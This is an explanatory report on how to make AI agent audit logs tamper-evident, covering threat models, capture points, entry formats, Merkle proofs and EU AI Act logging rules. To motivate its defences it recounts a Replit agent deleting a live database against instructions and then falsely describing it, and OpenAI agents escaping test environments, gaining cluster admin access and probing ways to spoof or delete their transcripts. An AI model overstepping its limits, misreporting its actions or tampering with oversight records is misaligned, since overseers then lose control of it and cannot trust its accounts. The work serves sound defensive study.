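# Layered protection for AI agent audit logs: trusted hardware, redundancy and cryptographic commitments

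## What an agent's audit record is and who might falsify it

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to run commands, call outside services or change data, usually in a long series of steps and often with nobody watching each one. Its audit record, or log, is an ordered list of entries describing what it did, kept so that other people can check it later. A separate component, the recorder, observes the agent's actions and writes the entries. An entry's payload is its full content, such as a command and its result.

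Companies have logged the activity of employees and ordinary programs for decades, but those logs are often inadequate when an agent does the work. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes enterprises running agents that chain many service calls and start other agents without continuous human supervision. According to figures it cites, only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the password-like strings that programs present to a service. A database that receives a command under a shared key can log the key, but not which of the agents holding it sent the command.

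*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) defines an agent action as any discrete step: a tool call, a decision at an approval gate, a request that hands work to another agent, or an outside effect such as a file write. The paper argues that the harm usually lies in a sequence of steps. An investigator therefore needs to know what the agent had read, which policy check ran, whether a person approved, which environment the command ran in, and the order of these events. Existing monitoring products collect much of this to help a cooperative operator debug, but the operator can change the logs, and an audit record has to convince people who do not trust the operator.

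Suppose a company's agent maintains its customer database, making one tool call a second. The recorder, for now an ordinary program on the same machine (the host), writes one entry per call. After every 100 entries it closes the batch, or epoch, and computes a commitment, a short value that will no longer match if anyone changes one of those entries. It then sends that value to a party outside the company. Just after entry 5,250, about 87 minutes into the run, an intruder gains full administrator rights on the host. By then the recorder has committed 52 epochs, covering entries 1 to 5,200. Entries 5,201 to 5,250 are still on the host in an unfinished batch, and every entry from 5,251 onwards comes from a machine the intruder controls.

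### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit, a software-building platform. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. It did so during a code freeze, when nothing in the live system was supposed to change. SaaStr adds that the agent ignored repeated instructions, eleven of them in capital letters, and that the team had not realised it had direct access to the live database during development work.

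Even without any forgery, it was hard to establish afterwards what had happened. The agent admitted to Lemkin that it had run unauthorised commands and said it had panicked at empty query results. It also told him that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) would not work. Lemkin then recovered the data by hand. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's account of the deletion, because it was wrong. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and, according to NDTV, promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened".

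An agent's explanation of its conduct is newly generated text, and in this case part of it was false. Bindschaedler and colleagues use the same kind of incident to set out what a postmortem has to establish: which tool call ran, which guardrail evaluated it, and whether a human approved. A log can answer those questions if it exists and both sides accept it. Getting both sides to accept it is harder, because the platform's operator would normally supply the log and has a commercial interest in what it contains.

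A year later, in July 2026, OpenAI agents meant to stay inside isolated test environments gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### Who might falsify the record, and how

An agent's audit record needs what security engineers call integrity. Schneier on Security's *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* defines this as a guarantee that nobody modifies data without authorisation and that every transformation of the data can be verified. At least five parties could have a reason to compromise the record's integrity.

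The agent itself is one of the parties that might falsify its audit record. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents researched ways to spoof, edit or delete their own transcripts during the July 2026 incident. However, Redwood Research reports no successful edit of the authoritative transcripts and few signs that the agents wanted to deceive people.

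*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) distinguishes an ordinary agent from an intruder with root access, the highest level of administrator rights. An ordinary agent can reach the log only through the recorder's interface. An intruder with root access can stop the recorder, rewrite the storage underneath it and rebuild the whole log so that its internal checks pass again. Zhang's system, PunkGo, defends against the ordinary agent and leaves the root-level intruder out of scope. Zhang writes that defending against root access takes both trusted hardware and copies of the log's summary value held elsewhere. But an agent can become a root-level adversary if it breaks out of its confinement and gains administrator rights, as OpenAI's did.

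The operator, meaning the company that runs the agent, already has access that an intruder would have to steal. It administers the host and often holds the signing keys, and a lawsuit after an expensive accident could give it a motive to falsify the record. The cloud provider controls the physical machine. Without special protection, it can read the recorder's memory, replace its program, or restore the whole machine from an old snapshot so that a stale log passes for the current one. The log keeper stores the record or its commitments for others. It can lose or withhold entries, and it can equivocate, which means showing different people different histories of the same log.

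Bindschaedler and colleagues consider four attacks on a log: editing, deletion, reordering and equivocation. Cutting off the end of the log is worth separating from other deletions, and two more attacks can happen before or while an entry is written. Suppose that entry 4,217 in the example records a command that deletes the customer table.

| Falsification | What happens in the example | Who is well placed to do it |
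|---|---|---|
| Edit | Entry 4,217 now describes a routine backup check | Anyone who can write to the storage |
| Delete | Entry 4,217 disappears and the later entries close the gap | Anyone who can write to the storage |
| Cut off the end | The log stops at entry 4,216, as if the agent had shut down there | An intruder hiding recent activity; a cloud provider restoring a snapshot |
| Reorder | A manager's approval, which came after the deletion, moves in front of it | The operator |
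| Equivocate | The auditor receives a log with the deletion, the customer a log without it | The operator or the log keeper |
| Omit an action | The agent deletes the table by a route that the recorder does not observe | The agent, or an operator who configured the recorder badly |
| Write a false entry | The recorder writes that a manager approved the deletion, though nobody did | Whoever controls the recorder or what reaches it |

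Editing, deleting, truncating, reordering and equivocating all affect existing records, so a checker with an older copy or commitment has something to compare. If an action was never logged, the checker has no earlier record of it to compare. A log is complete if every action that should have an entry has one. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their design's goals, and the design protects only the events that reach the recorder. Zhang lists completeness among PunkGo's guarantees, but the guarantee covers only actions that pass through PunkGo's kernel, the trusted core of the system, and assumes that the kernel works correctly.

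### Hashes, keys and trusted hardware

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. An auditor who recorded an entry's hash when the entry was written can therefore check years later whether the entry has changed. But computing a hash requires no secret, so if the entry and its hash are on the same disk, an intruder can edit the entry and replace the old hash with one that matches.

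A message authentication code (MAC) is computed from a log entry and a secret key, so an intruder without the key cannot make an edited entry look genuine. But anyone who checks the code needs the same key and could therefore have produced the code too. If the company and its auditor share a key and later disagree, a judge cannot tell from the code which of them wrote the entry.

With a digital signature, the recorder signs using a private key, and anyone can verify the signature using the matching public key, which cannot be used to sign. That makes signatures the better choice for disputes between organisations. Both methods fail once an intruder copies the secret key, and anyone who administers the host can get at a key stored in a file there. Logs also link their entries in hash chains or Merkle trees, so that a single value, the log head, represents the whole history up to a given entry.

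Trusted hardware addresses the problem of the stolen key. It includes processor features and separate devices that protect code and keys even from the machine's administrator. One common form is the enclave, an isolated area in which a program runs. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), an enclave guarantees a customer who distrusts the cloud provider that the provider cannot read the data in memory or replace the code it promised to run. The customer verifies the code through attestation, in which the hardware uses its own key to sign a statement identifying the running program. In the example, a customer could confirm that the genuine recorder is running. Attestation does not ensure that the host passes true information to that recorder.

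*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) states that no cryptographic method can prevent the deletion of log entries. Preventing deletion takes a medium that can be written but not erased, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. The paper gives the example of Clifford Stoll, who once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Cryptography offers tamper evidence, a mismatch that appears only if someone checks the log against a value or key that the forger could not reach. Even then, if entry 4,217 is missing, the mismatch alone does not show whether the machine did something improper that the log no longer contains or something proper whose entry was lost.

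### The Schneier and Kelsey limit

Schneier and Kelsey studied a machine that keeps a log, might be taken over by an attacker, and only occasionally contacts a second, trusted machine. Their examples included electronic wallets that report to a bank from time to time and mobile software agents running on a hostile host. They noted that no security measure can protect entries written after an attacker takes control, because the machine then writes whatever the attacker wants, but a good design can protect earlier entries. Their design replaces the secret key after every entry and destroys the old one, so an attacker who arrives later cannot find the keys needed to forge earlier entries.

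For the database agent, the limit falls between entries 5,250 and 5,251. Entries up to 5,250 can be safe if the recorder had prepared for a takeover, though how much of the unfinished batch survives depends on the design. Later entries may be true, but the log is no evidence that they are. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept the same boundary for agent logs almost thirty years later.

The system's designer chooses how often the logging machine contacts the trusted one, a choice Schneier and Kelsey compare to turning a knob. With a fast and reliable connection, the machine would send each entry as it wrote it. With less frequent contact, entries wait on the host. The exposure window is the time between an action and the moment its entry is committed beyond the operator's reach. In the example, the machine makes contact every 100 seconds, so entry 5,201, the first of its batch, would have waited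 99 seconds for entry 5,300 to complete the epoch. More frequent contact shortens the wait for honest entries, but it doesn't protect entries written after an intruder takes over, since the intruder can send false ones just as promptly.

The log may also not reveal when the takeover happened, which Schneier and Kelsey call the primary limitation of their work. A patient attacker leaves the old entries alone and keeps writing normal-looking new ones. Hours later, the attacker can stage a fake break-in so that investigators date the compromise too late. If the intruder in the example did this at entry 9,000, an auditor who believed the staged attack would trust 3,750 entries written after the real takeover. Schneier and Kelsey expect that a break-in will often trigger an alarm entry first, and that the attacker will want to remove it, which would be detectable. That is a reasonable hope, but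 it depends on the attacker setting off an alarm.

The limit applies to whichever machine writes the entries. A recorder inside trusted hardware or on a separate machine may keep working correctly after an intruder takes over the host. Its later entries can then be trusted, but only for actions it observes without relying on the host. If it learns about the agent's actions from the host, it will record whatever the intruder sends.

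### Why the layers have to differ

Defence in depth means placing several safeguards behind one another so that the failure of one does not expose everything. Schneier on Security gives the example of a house that contains a kitchen fire with fire doors and independent smoke alarms. OpenAI similarly concluded in its technical report on the July 2026 incident that the controls that prevent, detect and mitigate an attack must be robust and independent of one another.

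Layers of protection need to be independent because a shared weakness can defeat them all at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three layers has a 5% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. But if one administrator password opens all three, and an intruder has a 2% chance of stealing it that year, the chance of losing everything is at least 1 in 50, which is 160 times as high. Improving any one layer would barely change that. Similarly, three copies of a log in one cloud account amount to one layer, because one login can delete them all.

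Trusted hardware, outside copies and cryptographic commitments are a promising combination because they typically fail in different ways. A flaw in a processor can expose the keys inside it, but it does not erase a copy held by another organisation. The holders of copies may collude or share an administrator, but that does not help anyone find two entries with the same hash. Commitments stop protecting the log when a thief obtains the signing key or when nobody outside has kept the earlier values. An independent party called a witness guards against the second failure by signing a log head only if it extends the head the witness signed before.

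However, the protection is uneven across the seven falsifications. To edit entry 4,217 unnoticed, a forger would have to get past the commitment to its epoch, the outside party that holds this commitment, and every surviving copy of the entry. These safeguards don't expose a false approval that the recorder wrote at the time, because its hash is valid, the witness signs a log head that includes it, and each copy reproduces it exactly. They also can't reveal an action that the recorder never observed, since it has no hash, signature or copy. Preventing such omissions depends on where the recorder sits and what it can observe from there.

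## Deciding what to record and where to capture it

When the database agent deletes the customer table, the command passes through several pieces of software. The model produces a request in text. The agent framework, the program that runs the model in a loop, turns that text into a call to a database tool. The tool opens a connection through the operating system and sends the command over the network to the database server. A recorder at each of these points would capture the deletion in a different form and with different gaps.

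### Five capture points

The easiest way to record an agent's actions is to have the agent report them. Its report can include the purpose of a command, which is hard to infer from the command alone. But the report can be incomplete or false, as when the Replit agent gave a false account of a deletion it had carried out. A transcript that other software keeps is also at risk if the agent can reach it. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, cites the investigation of the July 2026 OpenAI incident, which found that agents had successfully demonstrated spoofing tool calls in a few cases. He concludes that evidence should not depend exclusively on records inside an environment that the agents can influence.

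Many frameworks let a developer register a callback, a function that the framework runs at each step. The callback receives the tool's name, arguments and result as structured data, but no record of what happens inside the tool. If the agent tells a shell tool to run a script, and the script sends forty commands to the database, the framework reports only one call. Callbacks often run with the same permissions as the agent's tools, so code that the agent executes may be able to disable them. The operator can also disable them by changing a setting.

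A gateway is a separate service between the agent and its tools. It checks each call against a policy, forwards it and returns the response, so it can record the exact command and can also refuse it. It can't record commands that bypass it. The Replit agent had direct access to the live database, so a gateway in front of the approved tools would have recorded nothing about a command sent that way. To close such routes, the operator has to give the database password only to the gateway and have the network refuse connections to the database from anywhere else. Even then, the gateway records a script as one call unless the script's own commands also pass through it.

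The operating-system kernel handles every request by a program to open a file, start another program or use the network. Linux can log these requests, known as system calls, through its audit system, auditd, or through eBPF, which attaches small programs to events in the kernel. A recorder at this level captures activity from programs that bypass the framework and the gateway. However, as Zhang points out, it logs that a process opened a file without connecting this to a particular agent's task or permission. A draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, similarly states that existing audit mechanisms often capture isolated system events without consistently representing delegation or the user's intent.

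Kernel logs may record little about an agent's actions. The deletion of the customer table, for example, happens on the database server, so the kernel of the agent's host records only that a process wrote some bytes, probably encrypted, to a connection. Filtering rules may exclude even that event, and the system may lose entries under load. An intruder with root access can also stop the logging or edit auditd's plain-text files.

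A firewall or proxy on separate hardware can keep recording after an intruder takes over the host. It logs the destination, time and volume of each connection, but it cannot read an encrypted command unless the company sets it up to decrypt the traffic. It also misses actions that stay on the host, such as deleting a local file.

| Capture point | What it records of the table's deletion | How the deletion could escape it |
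|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | A description of the command and its purpose, true or false | The agent leaves it out |
| Framework callback | Tool name, arguments and result | A script contacts the database itself |
| Gateway | Exact command, policy verdict, any approval, response | The agent finds a password and connects directly |
| Operating-system kernel | Process, connection, time and number of bytes | A filter excludes the event, or an intruder stops the logging |
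| Network | Source, destination, time and volume | The agent relays the command through another permitted service |

The gateway produces the most useful entries, but kernel and network records can expose traffic that bypassed it. For detailed matching, Zhang suggests comparing the actions that agents declare with eBPF traces, but describes mapping system calls to agent actions as an independent research problem. A coarse rule such as "only the gateway may connect to the database" avoids most of that difficulty, because a single firewall record of a connection from another machine is enough reason to investigate.

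### The eight fields of an entry

The recorder needs to store each action it observes in a format that investigators can use to answer their questions. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose an entry with eight fields. The right-hand column gives invented values for entry 4,217.

| Field | What it holds | Entry 4,217 |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments that the model proposed | Database tool: delete the customer table |
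| Policy evaluation | Which guardrails checked the proposal, their verdicts and the policy version | Destructive-command rule, version 12: allow |
| Human approval | Who approved, what prompt they saw and when | Empty |
| Execution | The exact command sent to the tool | The deletion command, with the table's full name |
| Effects | The return value, change of state or error | Success; the table no longer exists |
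| Context provenance | Documents and earlier outputs that the agent used, and the environment | A support ticket and the output of entry 4,216; production |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent program, tool wrappers and add-on packages | Three hashes, one from a package updated that morning |
| Delegation provenance | Which agent asked, the matching entry in its log, and the authority it passed on | A scheduling agent; its entry 310; authority over test tables only |

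An investigator could see from this entry that the guardrail allowed a destructive command without human involvement, and that the agent had authority only over test tables but acted in production. Keeping intent and execution in separate fields also helps distinguish a bad request by the model from a command that other software altered before it ran.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning because reasoning traces vary between models and versions, they raise privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid logging them. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed logging format for agents, allows an optional hash of the reasoning. To protect personal data, it records only hashes of inputs and outputs. A separate store of payloads is therefore essential, because an investigator could not tell from a hash of the arguments alone which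 table the agent deleted.

Some fields can also be verified more reliably than others. A gateway can take the intent, execution and effects from traffic it handles, but it usually depends on the framework for the context and on whatever system asked the manager for the record of approval. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore recommend that the approval carry a signature tying the approver to that specific action. A delegation between organisations should likewise include a signed token stating its scope. The delegation field would be empty for requests that agents exchange outside the recorded channels. This gap is realistic, since Brömme notes that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board in the July 2026 incident.

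To test whether their format helps investigators, Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in synthetic agent logs and searched for them. Their main scenario was a prompt injection, in which a malicious instruction hidden in a document influences the agent's later actions. They compared lookups in their format's structured fields with keyword searches of a plain JSON text log, measuring precision, the share of results that are correct. The keyword search for guardrail checks returned 79 matches, of which one was correct, for a precision of 0.013. The search for the delegation behind the destructive action returned 13 matches, again with one correct, for a precision of 0.077. The structured lookups had a precision of 1.0 on both queries.

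The test probably overstates the advantage of the structured lookup. The keyword search used generic terms such as "guardrail", while the structured lookup used the exact name of the rule. Searching the plain log for that name might have worked much better, if the log contained it. The keyword search also found the right event, though this required reading 79 entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues wrote the queries themselves and acknowledge that the improvement partly reflects the search software and that plain JSON is not a mature audit system. They also replayed 38 events from real runs of a coding agent to measure speed and storage, but these events included no approvals or delegations.

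The result for reconstructing a whole chain of events is more persuasive. The plain log scored zero because its entries had no pointers to one another, and a better keyword search could not have found links that nobody recorded. The structured format needs a modest amount of extra storage, at 476 bytes per entry against 272 for the plain log.

Brömme recommends that a company treat actions according to their risk, committing external tool calls, privilege changes and approvals immediately while keeping routine messages locally and committing them in periodic batches. It is safer to use risk to decide how soon to commit an entry than whether to record it at all, because the harm may come from a sequence of steps that each look routine.

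### Writing the intent before the action

The effects field has no value until the action ends. If the recorder waits for that value before writing anything, a crash during the action leaves no record of it. In the example, the host might fail two seconds after the database receives the deletion command. The log would end at entry 4,216, and the agent would appear to have stopped before it did any damage.

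The remedy is to write the entry in two parts. The gateway first writes an intent record containing the proposed call, the policy verdict, any approval and the provenance fields, and it forwards the command only after storage confirms the write. When the response arrives, the gateway writes a result record that refers to the intent record. The company can keep both records under the number 4,217. If the gateway cannot write the intent record, it has to refuse the call, so a full disk will stop the agent.

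Writing two records per call adds little overhead for an agent that makes one call a second. Sharif estimates that preparing and signing a record takes about 2 milliseconds, so two would take about 4 milliseconds, or 0.4% of the time between calls. The agent would produce 172,800 records a day. At Sharif's estimate of 800 to 2,000 bytes for a record with optional fields, these would take up 138 to 346 megabytes, not counting the payloads.

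Sharif puts recording before execution mainly to obtain evidence of enforcement. A log written afterwards can list a denial without showing that any check took place before the action. Sharif therefore requires the recorder to write denials and referrals to a human before execution. In systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, the recorder must also write every change to outside data, every payment and every delegation before execution.

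However, the recorder itself labels a record as "pre-execution". Sharif treats a false label as a violation of the format, but an auditor with only the finished log may be unable to detect one. In the example, the intent and the result usually belong to the same epoch, so the outside party receives one commitment covering both, up to 99 seconds after the action. That commitment fixes the order in which the recorder listed them, but it cannot confirm that the intent record existed before the command ran. For that, the gateway would have to hold the command until the outside party had received a commitment to the intent record. A company might reasonably accept that delay for deleting a table, though not for every query.

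An intent record without a result shows that the gateway authorised the call, but not its outcome. The command may never have left the host, may still be running, or may have succeeded just before a crash, so an investigator should assume that it could have run and check the database. The gateway can reduce the ambiguity by recording a timeout as the result if no response arrives within, say, a minute. A denied call needs no result record, because nothing should have run.

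A result without an intent record is more worrying, because the action ran and no surviving record shows that a check preceded it. The call may have skipped the check, the recorder may have written the records in the wrong order, or somebody may have removed the intent record. If both records are missing, comparing intents with results won't reveal the action.

Sharif also requires an error record when the agent resumes after a crash, to document the gap. If a session ends without a closing record, the monitoring system should add one marked as a failure. These records show that a gap exists but cannot restore the missing information. An intruder who caused the crash would also benefit if the records made it look like an ordinary failure. Whether the last intent record survives such an attack depends on whether the logging system can secure it before the intruder interferes.

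### Self-recording and independent recording

Sharif distinguishes self-recording, in which the agent writes its own audit records, from independent recording, in which another component does. The draft bases the choice on five trust levels, L0 to L4. Self-recording is acceptable at L0 and L1, where the agent has no cryptographic identity or only one that it signed itself. From L2 upwards, where an outside authority has issued the agent's identity, a separate component should write the records and sign them with its own key. This component can be a gateway, a neighbouring process or an external monitor, and each record must identify it. In the IETF draft *AGTP-LOG* (2026), the platform that operates the log likewise signs the entries, so an agent without the platform's key cannot forge them.

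Sharif argues that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit or alter records. This is reasonable if the agent is the only suspect, but the operator usually runs the gateway and holds its key. A company could therefore meet the draft's definition of independent recording and still control everything the recorder writes. Protecting the records from the operator requires a recorder the operator cannot alter, or evidence from another party.

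The draft's formal standing is weak. Version 01, the current one, is dated 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. It added the rules on writing before acting and on independent recording; under the first version, from March 2026, a log written entirely after the event could conform fully. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, and the IETF describes all such documents as work in progress. Its tracker listed the first version of Sharif's draft as an individual submission with no publication stream. The words "Standards Track" on the front page express the author's intention, so a vendor that advertised conformity with an "IETF standard" for agent logs on this basis would be referring to one author's proposal.

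### Why the log alone cannot show completeness

The database agent could make 5,250 calls in one run, all through the gateway. In a second run, it could make the same calls at the same moments and also delete a backup over a direct connection. The recorder would receive identical input in both runs, so it would write identical entries with identical hashes. An auditor who has only the log couldn't tell the runs apart, so if they judged the first log complete, they would wrongly judge the second complete too.

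Sequence numbers reveal that somebody removed a numbered entry, but not that an action never received a number. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a missing epoch breaks the chain between epochs, but the log alone cannot reveal that somebody suppressed an event within an epoch.

An auditor therefore needs information from outside the log. According to Brömme, any completeness check requires an independent source for the set of expected events. In the second run, the firewall's record of a direct connection would reveal the missing action, and the database service's log might too. But each comparison tests completeness only against the second source. If the firewall and the database also failed to record the deletion, the auditor would find no discrepancy.

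The alternative is to ensure that every route available to the agent is recorded. An attested gateway could give outsiders evidence that the operator had not modified the gateway's program, but they would still need to know that the agent could not bypass the gateway.

### Testing PunkGo's answer

Zhang's PunkGo tries to make the log complete by having agents submit their actions to a trusted program. Zhang calls this program the kernel, though it is an ordinary program outside the operating-system kernel. It checks that the agent has permission for the target, reserves part of the agent's action budget, writes the entry and returns a receipt. If agents could act only through this program, every permitted action would leave an entry.

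The guarantee of a log entry covers only submitted actions that pass the permission check and fit within the agent's budget. In one of Zhang's tests, an agent submitted 20 actions, and the log recorded the 15 that were within its permissions but not the five that weren't. A security team would often want to see those five first, because repeated attempts on forbidden targets are an early sign of trouble. Zhang defends the omission as a deliberate trade-off, arguing that each attempt uses up budget, which discourages probing. But in the published sequence of steps, the permission check comes before any budget is deducted, so a refused attempt appears to use none. Zhang allows for logging refusals as an optional extension.

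Commands pose a more basic difficulty because PunkGo's kernel does not run them. The agent runs the command itself, then submits hashes of the input and output along with the exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes. The kernel checks that these values have the right format, but not that the hashes match real content or that the command ran as described. Zhang acknowledges that the kernel records what agents claim to have done.

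An agent can submit a command's genuine exit code only after the command has finished. If the kernel then rejects the submission because the agent lacked permission or budget, the command has already run and the log has no entry for it. The log also has no entry if the agent never submits the command. Human approval may have a similar weakness, since the kernel resubmits an approved command with its original payload, which must already include an exit code. For commands, PunkGo therefore controls only which reports enter the log, so something else has to control what the agent can do. Zhang leaves isolating the agent's working environment to the agent's side of the system.

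PunkGo's threat model also excludes an adversary with root access to the host. Zhang's main setting is a personal computer, where the owner normally has root access. The log can therefore help owners check their agents, but it cannot by itself convince an outsider who distrusts the owner.

The design would come much closer to recording everything the agent does if the recording program also executed the commands and a sandbox gave the agent no other way to act. Every action would then have to go through the kernel. The trusted program would also be larger, because it would have to handle every tool the agent uses.

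### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act will require logs from some AI systems, but it sets a much lower standard than the designs above. *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to monitoring the system after release, and to monitoring by the organisations that use it.

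Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Providers are broadly the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system, as the appliedAI Institute notes. These rules apply to high-risk systems, which include those for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and certain safety-related systems under the product laws in Annex I. The database agent would probably fall outside the rules if it only maintained customer records.

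As of December 2026, none of these logging duties applies. Zhang, writing in February, gives the start date as 2 August 2026, which was correct at the time. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

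The postponement did not change the wording of the three articles, according to the list of amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). One new provision could still narrow them for Annex I systems by letting the Commission limit specific requirements, including those of Articles 12 and 19, where product law already gives equivalent protection.

Sharif's draft is an unreliable guide to these rules. Its August revision still gives the old start date, more than three weeks after the change took effect. It also presents certain details, such as the reference database and the people who verified a match, as general requirements of Article 12, when they come from Article 12(3), which covers only remote biometric identification systems.

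The three articles do not require tamper evidence, an independent recorder or an intent record before each action. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 requires automatic recording but prescribes no cryptographic protection. A provider could apparently comply by keeping ordinary log files on its own servers for six months, even though its administrators could change any entry without leaving a mismatch.

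## Committing to the record with hashes, keys and signatures

An administrator can edit an ordinary log file without leaving a mismatch because nothing else depends on its earlier contents. A recorder can create that dependence with a few hash computations per entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues do this with a recorder that fixes the exact bytes of each entry, links the entries into a chain, builds a tree over each epoch and links the epochs to one another.

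### From an entry to a log head

A hash function works on bytes, and the same entry can be encoded as bytes in many ways. Programs may put the tool's name before or after the arguments, or write the same number as 100 or 1e2. Each version has a different hash, so a harmless conversion could make an entry look tampered with. Bindschaedler and colleagues use deterministic CBOR, a binary format that allows only one order of fields and one way of writing each number. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that authorises agents' tool calls from a separate machine and uses a canonical form of JSON for the same purpose.

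For each entry, the recorder stores the payload separately and writes a short record. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, this record contains an identifier, a sequence number, the payload's hash, the preceding record's hash, the time, the tool's name and the recorder's identity. All the later steps use these records, so a checker can test the log's order and integrity without reading any payloads.

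Each record includes the hash of the one before it, forming a hash chain. If someone edits record 4,217, its hash no longer matches the value in record 4,218. The forger can correct that value, but doing so changes the hash of record 4,218 and breaks the next link, so the forger has to change every record to the end of the log. The intruder who arrives just after entry 5,250 would have to rewrite 1,034 records. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured about 48 microseconds per record in a chain, so this would take about a twentieth of a second. The chain is therefore useful only if somebody has kept a later hash where the forger can't reach it.

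Chains are also slow to check. To prove that record 4,217 belongs to the log, the company has to give an outsider who holds the latest hash every record from there to the end. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. It combines the records' hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one value, the root, is left.

A toy rule for combining two values multiplies the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adds the results and keeps the last two digits. Suppose four entries have the hashes 12, 45, 80 and 31.

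| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combine entries 1 and 2 | 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351 | 51 |
| Combine entries 3 and 4 | 3 × 80 + 7 × 31 = 457 | 57 |
| Combine the two pairs | 3 × 51 + 7 × 57 = 552 | 52 |

An auditor who has kept only the root, 52, wants to check entry 3. The company sends the entry, its neighbour's hash, 31, and the result for the other pair, 51. The auditor hashes the entry to get 80, combines 80 with 31 to get 57, then combines 51 with 57 to get 52, which matches the root. If the company had altered the entry so that its hash was 26, the same steps would have given 95 and then 18. Swapping entries 3 and 4 would have given a root of 24. With this toy rule, a forger could easily find other values that lead to 52, but nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-256.

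The values that the company sends form an inclusion proof, which contains one hash for each level of the tree. An epoch of 100 entries has seven levels, so a proof takes 7 hashes of 32 bytes, or 224 bytes. A tree over 100,000 entries needs only 17 hashes, or 544 bytes. Zhang reports proofs of 448 bytes for a log of 10,000 entries, exactly 14 hashes. The format in which a program sends the hashes can make proofs larger. Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal (2026), in *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments*, also needed 14 hashes at that size, but their proofs averaged 1,006 bytes, probably because their program writes each hash as text.

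The recorder and the checker must handle an unpaired hash the same way. Yağız and colleagues move it up a level unchanged, while Bindschaedler and colleagues duplicate the last leaf. Duplication gives a log of three entries the same root as a log of four in which the third entry appears twice. The checker can tell the two logs apart by their sequence numbers, since the extra entry would repeat one.

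The last step links the epochs. If M_t is the Merkle root of epoch t, the epoch root is

R_t = H(M_t || R_(t-1)),

where H is the hash function and || means that one value follows the other. For the first epoch, number 0, the recorder uses 32 zero bytes in place of the missing earlier root. Entry 4,217 falls in epoch 42, so R_42 depends on that entry and, through R_41, on everything before it. If someone deletes a whole epoch, the next root no longer fits any root that remains.

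An outsider who kept R_42 can check entry 4,217 with eight hashes: the seven in the inclusion proof and R_41. An outsider who kept only the latest epoch root also needs the Merkle root of every epoch since epoch 42, which can be about 1,000 hashes, or 32 kilobytes, in a log of 100,000 entries. A single growing tree is therefore better for outsiders who keep only the newest root, though a chain of epochs is convenient if somebody keeps them all.

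### Proving that a log has only grown

An inclusion proof shows that an entry belongs to one version of the log, but the company could still have replaced that version with another. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a tree that grows from left to right and can also be used to prove that a later version extends an earlier one. Crosby and Wallach call this an incremental proof, but it is now usually called a consistency proof.

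The toy log provides an example. Suppose an auditor recorded the root when the log had only three entries. Entry 3 had no partner, so under the rule that Yağız and colleagues use, it moved up unchanged, and the root was the last two digits of 3 × 51 + 7 × 80 = 713, or 13. The log now has four entries and the root is 52. The company sends the auditor 51, 80 and 31. The auditor combines 51 with 80 to get the old root, 13, then combines 80 with 31 to get 57, and 51 with 57 to get the new root, 52. Both roots depend on the same 51, which covers entries 1 and 2, and the same 80, which covers entry 3. The auditor can therefore tell that the first three entries have not changed, without seeing entries 1 and 2.

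In a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's tree-based prototype could prove that a randomly chosen event was present with about 3 kilobytes of data, while a hash chain would have required 800 megabytes. Hicks (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of transparency technologies, notes that Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, uses the same kind of tree. Zhang also chose this structure for PunkGo and left out the chain between entries, because the tree already fixes their order. Bindschaedler and colleagues keep both. One advantage is that the chain links each entry as soon as the recorder writes it, while an epoch's tree doesn't exist until the epoch is full.

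Crosby and Wallach also attach a 0 to each entry and a 1 to each pair of hashes before hashing them. Without these labels, a forger could present two joined hashes from inside the tree as an entry, and the proof would still be valid.

Proofs like these deter tampering only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that a logger who knows nobody will ever check a particular commitment is free to change the events it covers. Auditors can therefore choose at random which commitments to check, as long as every commitment has some chance of being chosen.

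### Keys that sign only one entry

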